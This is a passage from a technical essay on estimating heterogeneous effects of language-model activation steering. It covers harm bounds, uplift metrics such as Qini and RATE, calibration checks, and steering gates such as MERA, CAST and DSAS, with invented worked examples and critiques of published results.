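| Good either way | good | good | g |

The rate with treatment is p₁ = h + b and the rate without it is p₀ = s + b, so:

h − s = p₁ − p₀

Since s can't be negative, h is at least p₁ − p₀. The harmed are among those with a bad outcome under treatment, so h is at most p₁. They are also among those with a good outcome without treatment, so h is at most 1 − p₀. This gives:

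max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these bounds are sharp. Every value between them is compatible with the same two rates, so enrolling more people would make the estimates of the two bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds together. The share is known exactly only if the outcome is certain in at least one of the two conditions.

In the trial, warm steering counts as treatment and cold steering as no treatment. The share of people harmed is between 4.3% and 25.1%, or between one in 23 and one in four. The share spared is between 0% and 20.7%. The number needed to harm therefore corresponds to the lower bound on the share harmed, which is the most favourable reading of the data.

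Covariates can narrow the range. Kallus calculates the bounds within each group of similar people and averages them. Suppose that a question asked before the trial had divided the participants as follows (the split is invented, but it reproduces the trial's overall rates):

| Group | Share of people | Rate, warm | Rate, cold | Bounds on the share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AI companionship | 20% | 85% | 60% | 25% to 40% |
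| Does not | 80% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 0% to 10.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 25.1% | 20.7% | 5.0% to 16.1% |

The lower bound rises because warm steering has opposite average effects in the two groups, and these effects partly cancel in the overall rates. The upper bound falls because most members of the first group would have the profile with a cold chatbot too, so they can't count as harmed by a warm one.

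### Abstentions counted both ways

With a language model, paired runs can show how far such bounds could be from the truth. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B 400 questions it could not answer, such as who directed an obscure film. To make it abstain more often, they steered it with a sparse autoencoder feature that tends to be more active for unfamiliar names. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316.

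An answer counts here as the bad outcome, since it is probably made up. The model answered 268 questions without steering and 84 with it. These totals are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 84 reversals, where steering replaced an abstention with an answer. Che and Li ran every question both ways and found 13 reversals, along with 197 changes in the intended direction, from an answer to an abstention.

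They also ran two milder interventions on another 400 questions, each of which set the feature at a single token. One set it to the value that the published steering reaches, and the other set it to a value near the top of the feature's natural range.

| Intervention | Abstentions, without → with | Reversals the totals allow | Reversals in paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | 132 → 316 | 0 to 84 | 13 |
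| Single token, extreme value | 148 → 196 | 0 to 148 | 12 |
| Single token, natural value | 148 → 154 | 0 to 148 | 12 |

In all three cases the true value is much nearer the lower bound than the upper one, but it is never zero. The assumption that steering towards abstention never causes an answer would have been wrong each time. In the last row, the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero, yet 18 questions changed in the intended direction and 12 in the opposite direction.

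Che and Li used greedy decoding, so these reversals are not sampling noise. Some may be labelling errors, since the model that labelled the answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against human labels.

Knowing each question's topic would not have narrowed the range for the published steering. Che and Li used 100 questions each on cities, films, sports players and songs. With steering, the model answered 22, 18, 20 and 24 of them respectively, in each category fewer than the number it abstained on without steering. These counts are therefore the upper bounds, and they again add up to 84. The lower bounds are all zero because steering increased abstention in every category. A covariate narrows the range only if it separates inputs more sharply than topic does here.

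Reversals may not be as rare in people as they are in Gemma. The trial's data are equally consistent with 5% of people being harmed and with 25% being harmed.

### Whether to act on harm that nobody can observe

Statisticians disagree about whether the share harmed should influence a decision. Kallus argues that this share matters even when the average effect is zero, because a change that harms many people isn't harmless just because it helps as many others. Such a change may also be unfair or drive away the users it harms. Kallus proposes using the bounds to flag these changes.

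Mueller and Pearl go further and want decisions about treatment to weigh the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) examines a rule of this kind with a harm-aversion coefficient λ. It recommends treatment if:

average benefit − λ × share harmed > 0

Setting λ = 0 counts only the average, while λ = 2 adds a penalty of two units for each person harmed, on top of the loss already included in the average.

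In Che and Li's results, bounds are sometimes enough to apply this rule. The published steering raised abstention by 46 percentage points and reversed at most 21% of questions. With λ = 2, its score is at least 46 − 2 × 21 = +4, so it passes even in the worst case. Setting one token to the extreme value raised abstention by 12 points and may have reversed anywhere from 0% to 37% of questions. Its score therefore lies between −62 and +12, which is too wide a range to determine whether it passes.

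One proposal for such cases is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret, which is the most one could lose by not choosing the other. Steering could lose 62 points and not steering only 12, so an analyst following this rule would not steer. The reversal rate in the paired runs was 3%, which gives steering a score of 12 − 2 × 3 = +6. Steering was therefore the better choice at λ = 2, but an analyst who could not observe the reversal rate and followed the rule would have rejected it.

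Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question the value judgement behind the rule. If the outcome is death, treating someone whom the treatment would kill loses one life, and so does withholding it from someone whom it would save. A positive λ counts the first death more heavily. Suppose a treatment would save 30 of 100 patients and kill 20. With λ = 1, the score is 10 − 20 = −10, so the rule withholds the treatment and ten more people die than if everyone were treated. Sarvet and Stensrud contrast the rule's definition of harm with an "interventionist" one, under which a treatment harms a patient if it worsens the expected outcome for people with the same relevant characteristics. Applying this definition requires only the CATE, or even just its sign.

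In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) reject the counterfactual approach altogether as "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause harm if doctors use it.

Mueller and Pearl replied with a hypothetical example meant to show that a treatment can kill some people even when it reduces deaths on average. In a randomised experiment, the treatment reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points, and the lower bound on the share of men it kills is zero. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it raises that bound to 21%.

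Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, found the same harm using averages alone. The combined data identify the average effect separately for men who would choose the treatment and men who would not. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 70 in the second. These figures imply that 70% of the men would choose the treatment, so of every 100 men it saves 49 and kills 21. A doctor can use the averages to decide whom to treat, but not the figure of 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, the lower bound on the share harmed is above zero exactly when the data show a harmful average effect, either overall or in a group defined by what people would have chosen.

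Kallus's formulas lead to a similar conclusion. The lower bound on the share harmed is the average size of the CATE over the groups where treatment does harm, so any harm provable from the data already appears in the CATE. If each group receives whichever option is better for it on average, the lower bound on the share given the wrong option is zero. A harm-averse rule can still reject such a policy, but only because of harm that can't be proved from the data. The bounds are therefore more useful as a reason to look for better covariates than as a term in the decision.

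Researchers could easily collect one such covariate in a trial of steered chatbots by asking participants whether they would choose a warm or a professional tone before assigning one at random. Some companies already offer users this choice. If warm steering harmed mainly those who would have chosen the professional tone, its average effect would be worse in that group than in the other.

Harm-averse rules also need a default, because they treat harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing, and Kirk and colleagues' trial has no obvious one. Suppose a company with warm chatbots considers switching to cold ones. The switch would lower the rate of the dependency profile by 4.3 points, but up to 20.7% of users might develop the profile only with a cold chatbot. With λ = 2, the score lies between +4.3 and −37, and a company that minimises its worst-case regret keeps the warm chatbots.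 A company that already has cold chatbots keeps those, because switching would raise the average risk. The two companies therefore make opposite choices with the same evidence and values. Comparing the average rates would favour the cold chatbot for both, at least on this outcome.

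## Checking effect estimates on held-out outcomes: an advertising trial with 14 million records

Choosing by average effects works only if the estimated averages are right for each kind of person or prompt. When each unit has only one outcome, analysts cannot compare an estimate with the true effect. Instead, they predict effects on held-out data, then compare the outcomes of treated and untreated units with similar predictions. Much of this work comes from marketing, where finding customers whom an advertisement would persuade is called uplift modelling.

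Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, tested four estimators on data from the online advertising company Criteo. The data contain 13,979,592 records with 12 anonymised covariates, and 85% of the records are in the treated group. The outcome is whether the customer visited the advertiser's site, which 4.7% did. (The paper often calls these visits "conversions", which are a separate and much rarer outcome in the same data.)

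### Nearly random assignment

Singh first tried to predict from the covariates which customers were in the treated group. The AUROC was 0.509, and random guessing would give 0.5, so Singh concludes that assignment was nearly random.

With this many records, however, even a gap of 0.009 is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error would be about 0.0005 on a fifth of the data. A slight imbalance can matter because the effect of the advertisements is also small. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports visit rates in Criteo data of 4.85% with treatment and 3.82% without, a difference of 1.03 percentage points. With 85% of customers treated, these rates would give the overall rate of 4.7% that Singh reports. But Singh's four estimators predict average effects of only 0.70 to 0.74 points. If the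 rates are the same in both versions of the data, adjusting for the covariates removed almost a third of the raw difference. Customers who were already likely to visit may have been slightly more likely to be treated.

### Which estimator ranked the customers best

Singh trained the estimators on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The Qini score measures how well an estimator ranks customers by how much they benefit.

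| Estimator | Qini score | Extra visits from the top 20% of customers | Extra visits from the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.376 | 77.7% | 95.8% |
| X-learner | 0.362 | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| T-learner | 0.350 | 75.1% | 92.4% |
| Causal forest | 0.252 | not reported | not reported |

The S-learner, which fits one model with the treatment as an extra input, did best. The fifth of customers it ranked highest accounted for 3.9 times as many extra visits as a random fifth would have. The X-learner was designed for treatment groups of unequal size, but this design gave it no advantage here. Singh suggests that the S-learner did well because it pulls estimated effects towards zero, which helps when individual outcomes are very noisy.

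The causal forest's low score is weak evidence about the method, because the forest trained on only about 280,000 records, while the other estimators trained on 11.2 million. Singh used a single split and gives no confidence intervals for the Qini scores, so the lead of 0.014 over the X-learner may be due to chance.

The forest provides a 95% confidence interval for each customer's effect. The interval was entirely above zero for 1.9% of customers, whom Singh calls "confident persuadables", and entirely below zero for 0.1%, the "confident sleeping dogs". But if the advertisements affected nobody, accurate 95% intervals would put about 2.5% of customers in each category by chance. These counts are therefore no evidence that the advertisements persuaded anyone or put anyone off, and comparisons of large groups are more informative.

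### Average effects by predicted rank

Suppose an effect model, fitted to other data, predicts how much a steering vector will help with each of 50,000 held-out requests. A coin flip decides whether to steer each request. The analyst sorts the requests by predicted effect and divides them into five equal groups. The average effect in group k is:

γₖ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | predicted effect in group k]

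Because the steering was random, the estimate is simply the steered success rate minus the unsteered one. (If the propensities vary, the analyst can average the doubly robust pseudo-outcomes in each group instead.)

| Group | Predicted effect | Success, steered | Success, unsteered | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | +30 points | 62% | 50% | +12 points |
| Second | +20 | 60% | 52% | +8 |
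| Third | +10 | 55% | 51% | +4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lowest fifth | −10 | 47% | 51% | −4 |

Each measured effect has a standard error of about 1 point. The model ranks the groups correctly but overestimates the differences between them. The overall effect of +4 points does not show the harm to the lowest fifth.

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a vaccination campaign in Haryana, India, that combined small incentives, reminders and local ambassadors. On average, the campaign led to about 2.5 more measles vaccinations per village each month. It led to 13.2 more in the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effects, but 8.0 fewer in the lowest fifth (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4 fewer). Villages in the lowest fifth had higher vaccination rates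 to begin with, and the researchers suggest that small rewards may have weakened people's existing motivation.

A group's average can still hide harm to some of its members. The model gives every member a similar prediction, so a check based only on the predictions can't reveal that harm.

### The Qini curve

The Qini curve shows the total gain from treating only the highest-ranked share u of units. Write Q(u) for that gain, averaged over the whole population. Treating a random share u would yield uQ(1), and the Qini score is the area between the two:

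Qini = ∫ [Q(u) − uQ(1)] du, for u from 0 to 1

For the invented example, in percentage points:

| Share steered | Gain, highest-ranked first | Gain, random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The area is 1.6 points. The gain is largest when 60% to 80% of requests are steered, and it falls when the lowest fifth are steered too.

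Singh first divides the curve by the total gain, which would turn 1.6 into 1.6 / 4.0 = 0.4. This works for advertisements with a clearly positive average effect, but it works badly for steering, because when a vector helps some prompts and harms others equally, the total gain is zero and the score is undefined.

### Rank-weighted average treatment effects

Yadlowsky and colleagues define a family of measures that includes the unscaled Qini score. They start from how much more the highest-ranked share u benefits than the average unit:

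TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | highest-ranked share u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. In the example, it is 8 points for the top 20%, 6 for the top 40%, then 4, 2 and 0. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, averages this curve with weights α(u):

RATE = ∫ α(u) TOC(u) du

Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini score, which is 1.6. Setting α(u) = 1 gives the area under the curve (AUTOC), which is about 4.7. The two numbers are on different scales. AUTOC gives most weight to the highest-ranked units, while the Qini score weights the top and bottom of the ranking equally.

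In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, AUTOC was better at detecting differences when only about a tenth of units had any effect, and the Qini score was better when most did. The two metrics also gave different results in their test on Criteo data, which used 320,000 records for training and 320,000 for testing. They compared a causal forest with a forest that ranked customers by their chance of visiting without the advertisement. The causal forest's AUTOC was higher by 0.0036 (95% interval 0.0020 to 0.0053), about 25%, but the Qini scores were almost the same. The causal forest was better at finding the most responsive customers, but this advantage disappeared once more than about 10% of customers were treated.

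A RATE can also test whether a ranking is better than random. Researchers learned rankings from one large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment and tested them on another. None of the five rankings was significantly better than random in either trial, although earlier studies had reported that the benefit varied between patients. The benefit may still vary, because the trials may have been too small, or the covariates too uninformative, to detect the variation. For this reason, Sechidis and colleagues advise continuing to examine possible effect modifiers even after a non-significant overall test.

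These measures depend only on the order of the predictions. Multiplying every predicted effect by ten would leave the groups, the Qini score and AUTOC unchanged.

### The calibration regression

The regression of Chernozhukov and colleagues checks the size of the predictions. Write S(x) for the predicted effect and S̄ for its average. On held-out data, the analyst fits:

Y = baseline terms + β₁ (A − e(x)) + β₂ (A − e(x)) (S(x) − S̄) + noise

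Each unit has a weight of 1 / [e(x)(1 − e(x))]. The coefficient β₁ estimates the average effect, and β₂ estimates how much the true effect rises when the predicted effect rises by one point:

β₂ = Cov(τ(X), S(X)) / Var(S(X))

A slope of 1 means that predicted differences have the right size on average. A slope of 0 means that the predictions are unrelated to the true effects, or that the effects do not vary. In the invented example, β₁ is 4 points and β₂ is 0.4, and the two coefficients also correct the predictions:

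| Group | Predicted effect | Corrected: 4 + 0.4 × (predicted − 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | +30 | +12 |
| Third | +10 | +4 |
| Lowest fifth | −10 | −4 |

The slope was close to 1 in the vaccination study. In an earlier draft, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) also examined a microcredit trial with 5,551 households in Morocco. For borrowing, business output and profit, one of their methods gave slopes of about 0.25. The effects varied, but a predicted difference of 1,000 dirhams corresponded to a true difference of only about 250.

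A slope of 1 does not guarantee good predictions for individuals. A model whose only input is whether a prompt is about medicine can have a slope of 1 and still miss all the variation among medical prompts. The slope is also an average, so the predictions may be too extreme for some prompts and too moderate for others. The vaccination study shows that a treatment can seriously harm one group even when the slope is good and the average effect is positive.

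### Benchmarks with simulated effects

Researchers who want to measure the error directly often simulate the outcomes, so that they know every true effect. Curth, Svensson and colleagues show in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* how much the results can depend on the simulation. They studied a popular benchmark that combines real data on 747 premature infants with simulated outcomes. In published results, a neural network had an average error of 0.88 on this benchmark, and a causal forest had one of 3.8.

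The benchmark uses an exponential formula for untreated outcomes and a linear one for treated outcomes, so their difference is hard to learn directly. This puts the causal forest at a disadvantage. When Curth and colleagues changed the simulation to make the effect itself a simple linear function, the causal forest did best throughout. The average error was also misleading because a few extreme datasets dominated it. The spread of the effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across the 100 simulated datasets.

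Simulations are still useful for finding out why a method fails. But a ranking of estimators based on simulated steering effects would partly reflect the formula someone chose to generate those effects.

### Measuring the error with paired runs

Curth and colleagues suggest using data that contain both potential outcomes wherever possible, and mention software systems as one source. Steering experiments can supply such data. The experimenter trains the estimator on one outcome per prompt, then tests it on held-out prompts run both with and without steering.

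Let d be the measured effect on a held-out prompt, averaged over several independent draws per condition, and S the predicted effect. Then:

average of (d − S)² = average of (true effect − S)² + noise variance

The experimenter estimates the noise variance from the spread of the repeated draws and subtracts it. Suppose the five groups above had ten draws per condition for each prompt, and the true effect were the same for all prompts in a group. At success rates near 50%, the noise variance would be about 0.05.

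| Prediction | Average (d − S)² | After subtracting noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 0.0608 | 0.0108 | 10.4 points |
| +4 points for every prompt | 0.0532 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
| The corrected predictions | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 |

The model ranks the groups perfectly, but its predictions are less accurate than predicting the average effect for every prompt. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the difference of 0.0076 between the first two rows would have a standard error of about 0.002, so it would be large enough to detect.

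On real prompts, even a perfect estimate of the CATE would have some error, because effects vary among prompts with the same covariates. This variation adds the same amount to the errors of two predictors tested on the same prompts, so their errors can still be compared.

The experimenter can also use paired runs to test the indirect checks. They hide one outcome of each pair at random, calculate the group effects, Qini score and calibration slope from what remains, and compare these with the values from the full pairs. Repeating this many times shows how often a check ranks the better of two effect models higher. On small test sets, a check may often rank the worse model higher. In a group of 200 prompts with one outcome each, the average effect has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 1.6 points with ten paired draws per prompt.

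The experimenter can also hide outcomes according to a gate's decisions instead of at random. The checks then need estimated propensities, as the effect models do. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) notes that evaluation methods face the same challenges as the models they evaluate. Hiding outcomes this way would show how serious that problem is for steering, though only for the vectors and prompts tested.

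### Splitting the data

A steering experiment uses data at several stages, and reusing test prompts at any of them can make the results look too good. The experimenter therefore needs four separate sets of prompts:

1. one for building the steering vector;
2. one for choosing the layer and strength;
3. one for fitting the effect model, with cross-fitting inside it if necessary;
4. one for the final test.

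The second stage is easy to underestimate. Suppose steering does nothing, every prompt has a 50% chance of success, and the experimenter tries 110 combinations of layer and strength on the same 50 prompts. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best combination will appear to succeed about 68% of the time. Yadlowsky and colleagues chose one setting of their forests on the test data, but argue that the resulting bias was negligible with 12 possible values and 320,000 records. Few steering experiments have close to that many prompts.

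Random splitting is not enough when prompts resemble each other. Many datasets contain prompts made from templates, such as "I am a [job] and I think [claim]. Do you agree?" If prompts from the same template appear in both the training and test sets, the effect model can seem to generalise because it has learned how steering affects that template's prompts. All prompts from one template should therefore go into the same set.

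Holding out concepts too, as in ASTEER, is necessary only if the predictor must work for future vectors. When every concept uses the same prompts, the strictest test combines new concepts with new prompts.

The results of a single split depend partly on chance. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeated the split 250 times and reported the median results. In a steering experiment, the vector should normally stay fixed across repetitions, and the prompts used to train it should be left out. Rebuilding the vector each time would test the whole procedure instead of the vector the operator will use.

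### Clustering by prompt

Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about new prompts. If each prompt has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 prompts, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 1,000 runs then provide about as much information as 149 independent runs, and treating all 1,000 as independent would make the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

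The vaccination data had the same problem, since its 1,321 monthly records came from only 103 villages. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by village. For steering, a simple solution is to resample whole prompts, with all their runs, and recalculate the result each time. If prompts share templates, the experimenter should resample whole templates. A claim about new concepts also requires resampling concepts, since all the runs for one concept share a vector.

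### When the judge makes different errors on steered text

All these checks assume that the outcomes are right. Suppose a language model judges whether each answer succeeds. It accepts a share q of real successes and a share f of failures. If the true success rate is p, then:

judged success rate = q × p + f × (1 − p)

If q and f are the same with and without steering, the judged effect is (q − f) times the true one. If q is also greater than f, the errors shrink the judged effect but don't change its sign.

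But steering can cause failures that are rare in ordinary text. A strong vector for cheerfulness may make the model repeat "wonderful" until the answer makes no sense, and a judge may count this as cheerful. Then f is higher for steered text, and steering looks better than it is.

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, 300 answers succeed without steering and 300 succeed with it. Steering also produces 200 degenerate answers, and the judge wrongly counts 120 of them as successes. The judged success rate is 30% without steering and 42% with it, so a vector with no average effect on success appears to add 12 percentage points.

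The error can be much larger for some prompts. Suppose all 200 degenerate answers come from requests for advice. Without steering, 60 of these requests get a successful answer, and with steering none do. The true effect on them is −30 points, but the judge's labels give +30. An effect model trained on those labels would learn to predict that steering helps with requests for advice. The held-out checks would confirm its ranking, because the same judge labelled the test answers.

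Human labels on a random sample can correct this. For each condition:

corrected success rate = average judge label on all answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

If people label 200 answers from each condition, they should find that the judge wrongly accepted about 24 of the steered ones. The correction is −12 points, which brings the estimated average effect back to about zero. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 4.6 from the human labels alone, because it also uses the judge's labels on the other answers.

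However, subtracting 12 points from every prompt's effect would leave requests for advice at +18. The correction has to vary with the covariates, as in *Meta-Router*, or at least between the groups the analyst wants to compare. About 40 of the 200 labelled steered answers would be replies to requests for advice, and people would reject about 24 that the judge had accepted. The correction for this group is therefore −60 points, with a standard error of about 8, precise enough to show that steering makes answers to these requests worse.

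## Choosing which inputs to steer: calibrated thresholds in MERA and later gates

An operator with reliable effect estimates still needs a steering policy that uses them to choose which inputs to steer. Most published gates use a classifier's score for the input instead. One of them, MERA, also uses labelled questions to test whether its rule helps on average before deployment.

### Policy value and regret

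Let π(x) be 1 if a policy steers inputs with covariates x, and 0 if it does not. The value of the policy is the average outcome it produces:

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) τ(X)]

Steering nothing has the value E[Y(0)], and steering everything has the value E[Y(1)]. The best policy steers wherever τ(x) is above zero. The regret of any other policy is the value it gives up by comparison, which is the average size of the CATE over the inputs where it makes the worse choice:

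regret(π) = E[|τ(X)| × 1{π makes the worse choice at X}]

In the earlier invented example with five equal groups of requests, the effects were +12, +8, +4, 0 and −4 points, and 50.8% of requests succeeded without steering.

| Policy | Success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Steer nothing | 50.8% | 4.8 points |
| Steer only the highest fifth | 53.2% | 2.4 |
| Steer everything | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Steer the top three fifths | 55.6% | 0 |

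A gate that steers only the most promising fifth of inputs does worse here than steering every input. A new gate should therefore do better than both steering every input and steering none.

A policy learned from data depends on which data the analyst collects. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this field in economics, Opocher (2026) therefore averages regret over all the samples an analyst might have drawn. This average measures how well the procedure for choosing a policy performs, rather than how well any single policy it produces performs.

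### Deciding needs only the sign

Regret depends on whether the policy chooses correctly, so *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that choosing a treatment is a classification problem and does not require accurate effect estimates.

For example, the effect model's errors for the five groups are larger than those from predicting +4 for every request. But its predictions have the right sign wherever the effect isn't zero, so its regret is zero. Predicting +4 for every request leads to steering everything, which has a regret of 0.8 points.

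Bias is harmless only if the estimate keeps the correct sign. In the invented routing log, the raw comparison gave −30.5 points when the true average effect was +7.5, so it would have led to the wrong decision. With a bias of only 5 points, the estimate would still have been positive and the decision correct.

The sign of the effect is enough to decide whether to steer a single input when steering has no drawbacks. An operator who can steer only some of the prompts needs to rank them by effect. The operator also needs to know the size of the effects when steering has drawbacks, when choosing between steering strengths, or when trading one outcome against another.

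### The smallest shift that lowers the predicted error

In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) introduced MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention) for tasks with a known right answer, such as deciding whether a text message is spam. They define the error on a question as one minus the probability the model gives to the right answer. For each layer, they train a linear probe with weights w to predict this error from the activation h as w · h.

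MERA then uses the smallest shift v that brings the predicted error down to a threshold α:

minimise |v|² subject to w · (h + v) ≤ α

If the predicted error is already at or below α, the smallest shift is zero. Otherwise it is:

v = [(α − w · h) / |w|²] w

As an invented example, suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (2, 0.5), and the weights are w = (0.3, 0.4). The predicted error is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the bracket is (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.25 = −1.2, so the shift is (−0.36, −0.48). The new activation, (1.64, 0.02), has a predicted error of exactly 0.5. An activation with a predicted error of 0.55 would move a sixth as far, and one with a predicted error of 0.3 would not move.

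(The paper also gives a formula for the strength alone, which takes the larger of zero and the bracket. Read literally, it would leave the high-error activations alone and push the low-error ones up to α, so its sign must be a slip.)

MERA makes this calculation at every layer and token. α and the predicted error determine the steering strength, so the operator no longer has to choose it. The formula guarantees a lower predicted error, but the actual error may not fall, because a direction that detects failures may be poor at correcting them.

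Hedström and colleagues therefore test ten values of α on a separate set of labelled questions and pick the best of those that raise accuracy by more than a safety margin. If no value passes, MERA abstains, leaving the model unsteered on the whole task.

### A margin of twelve points

The safety margin is:

b = √[ln(2K/δ) / (2N)]

K is the number of thresholds tested, N is the number of calibration questions, and δ is the accepted chance of passing a threshold that doesn't help. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 250, the margin is √(7.6 / 500) = 0.123, so steering must add at least 31 right answers. For the two datasets of exam questions, which had 210 calibration questions each, the margin is 13.5 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 4,200 questions.

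The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, in proportion to the range of the values. The paper's appendix derives the margin for a performance score between 0 and 1, but MERA applies it to a change in accuracy, which can be −1, 0 or 1 on each question. That range is twice as wide, so the margin would have to be 24.7 points, not 12.3, for the proof to establish the claimed 99% confidence.

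In practice, 12.3 points is usually strict enough. Suppose steering changes the result on 20% of questions, half of them for the better. The measured change then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a useless threshold would pass less than once in 100,000 calibrations. Useless thresholds passing becomes a problem only if steering reverses nearly every result. The standard error is then 6.3 points, and each useless threshold has about a 2.6% chance of passing.

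Hedström and colleagues suggest avoiding the correction for testing ten thresholds by choosing α on one part of the calibration data and testing only that value on the rest. If 250 questions are split evenly, however, the same formula gives a margin of 14.6 points, so halving the data widens the margin by more than dropping the correction narrows it.

Such a wide margin also increases regret. Suppose steering at some threshold would correct 15% of answers and spoil 5%, a true gain of 10 points. The measured gain would exceed 12.3 points only about one time in five. If no other threshold did better, MERA would usually abstain, and its regret would average about 8 points.

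A simpler rule is to steer whenever the measured change is positive. If the true effect were a gain of 10 points, this rule would almost never fail to steer. If it were a loss of 1 point, the rule would wrongly steer about 36% of the time, for an average regret of 0.4 points. Opocher reports a proof by Hirano and Porter that, in large samples, this rule minimises the worst-case regret if mistakes in both directions count equally. Tetenov showed that the cut-off should be above zero for a planner who minds adopting a harmful treatment more than missing a useful one. MERA's margin suits an operator with a very strong preference of this kind.

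### Gains in 24 of 60 tests

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on five datasets and six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and read each model's answer in two ways. One table reports each gain as a share of the largest gain possible, and each loss as a share of the original accuracy. On this scale, MERA improved 24 of the 60 results, left 34 unchanged and lowered two by 0.01. A second table reports the raw changes in accuracy and shows losses of 2 and 4 points in cases that the first table lists as unchanged.

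Steering with a fixed strength was much less safe than MERA. Using the weights of a logistic probe as a fixed vector gave results from +0.88 to −1.00, where −1.00 means that accuracy fell to zero. MERA's advantage came partly from abstaining. On the two datasets of exam questions, it improved only 3 of 24 results.

Some results don't fit the stated margin. Without steering, the instruction-tuned Gemma model classified 90% of the financial texts in one test set correctly, so steering could add at most 10 points. MERA still steered the model, and accuracy rose by 2 points. The experiments may have used a smaller margin than the formula gives.

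The largest gains may also be less impressive than they look. On spam detection, MERA raised the accuracy of Qwen's instruction-tuned model by 78 points, from 10.8% to about 89%. Several other models also scored exactly 10.8% without steering, which suggests that they gave every message the rarer label. Giving every message the other label would score 89.2%. Steering may therefore have switched Qwen from one constant answer to the other. If so, it made Qwen mislabel nearly all of the 27 messages, out of 250, that it had previously labelled correctly.

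### An average guarantee and a rule based on risk

This possibility is compatible with MERA's guarantee, which covers average accuracy rather than accuracy on each input. The guarantee is also only relative to no steering, so a fixed vector applied to every input might do better than MERA.

MERA steers each input according to its predicted error rather than the predicted effect of steering, so the inputs with the highest predicted error get the largest shift even if others would benefit more. Calibration can show that this rule fails on average, but it cannot change how the rule ranks inputs.

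The threshold α also controls both which inputs are steered and how strongly. Raising it leaves inputs with moderate risk unsteered, but weakens the shift on every input still steered. When a value of α fails, the operator can't tell whether it selected the wrong inputs or set the wrong strength.

An operator could keep MERA's calibration step but replace the predicted error with an estimate of τ(x). The system would steer at a fixed dose whenever the estimate exceeds a cut-off, which the operator would choose on held-out paired runs. Because the dose is fixed, one set of steered and unsteered answers is enough to evaluate every cut-off. This design extends MERA's idea by reasoning alone, and whether it improves on a risk threshold is untested.

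### Gates that classify the input

Several other gates classify the input without predicting either error or effect.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method meant to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. CAST uses a condition vector, which separates the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and a behaviour vector, which makes the model refuse. It measures the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the answer. A grid search picks the threshold and layer with the highest F1 score for separating harmful from harmless training prompts.

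| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Classifying the input works well here because the kind of request determines the sign of the effect. Refusing is an improvement when the request is harmful and a loss when it is harmless. For goals such as accuracy, the topic does not determine the sign, so even a good topic classifier may do poorly at selecting which inputs to steer.

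CAST either steers fully or not at all. DSAS, from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, makes a gradual adjustment at every token. A logistic classifier at each layer estimates the probability g(h) that an activation comes from unwanted text, such as toxic language, and DSAS multiplies the steering shift by this probability:

h becomes h + g(h) × (shift at full strength)

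The researchers needed only 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences to steer towards, and another 32 non-toxic sentences that steering should leave unchanged. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a similar gradual gate for models that answer questions about images. The gate strengthens steering towards abstention when the model's activations suggest that a question is unanswerable, because steering every input equally can also suppress answers to answerable questions.

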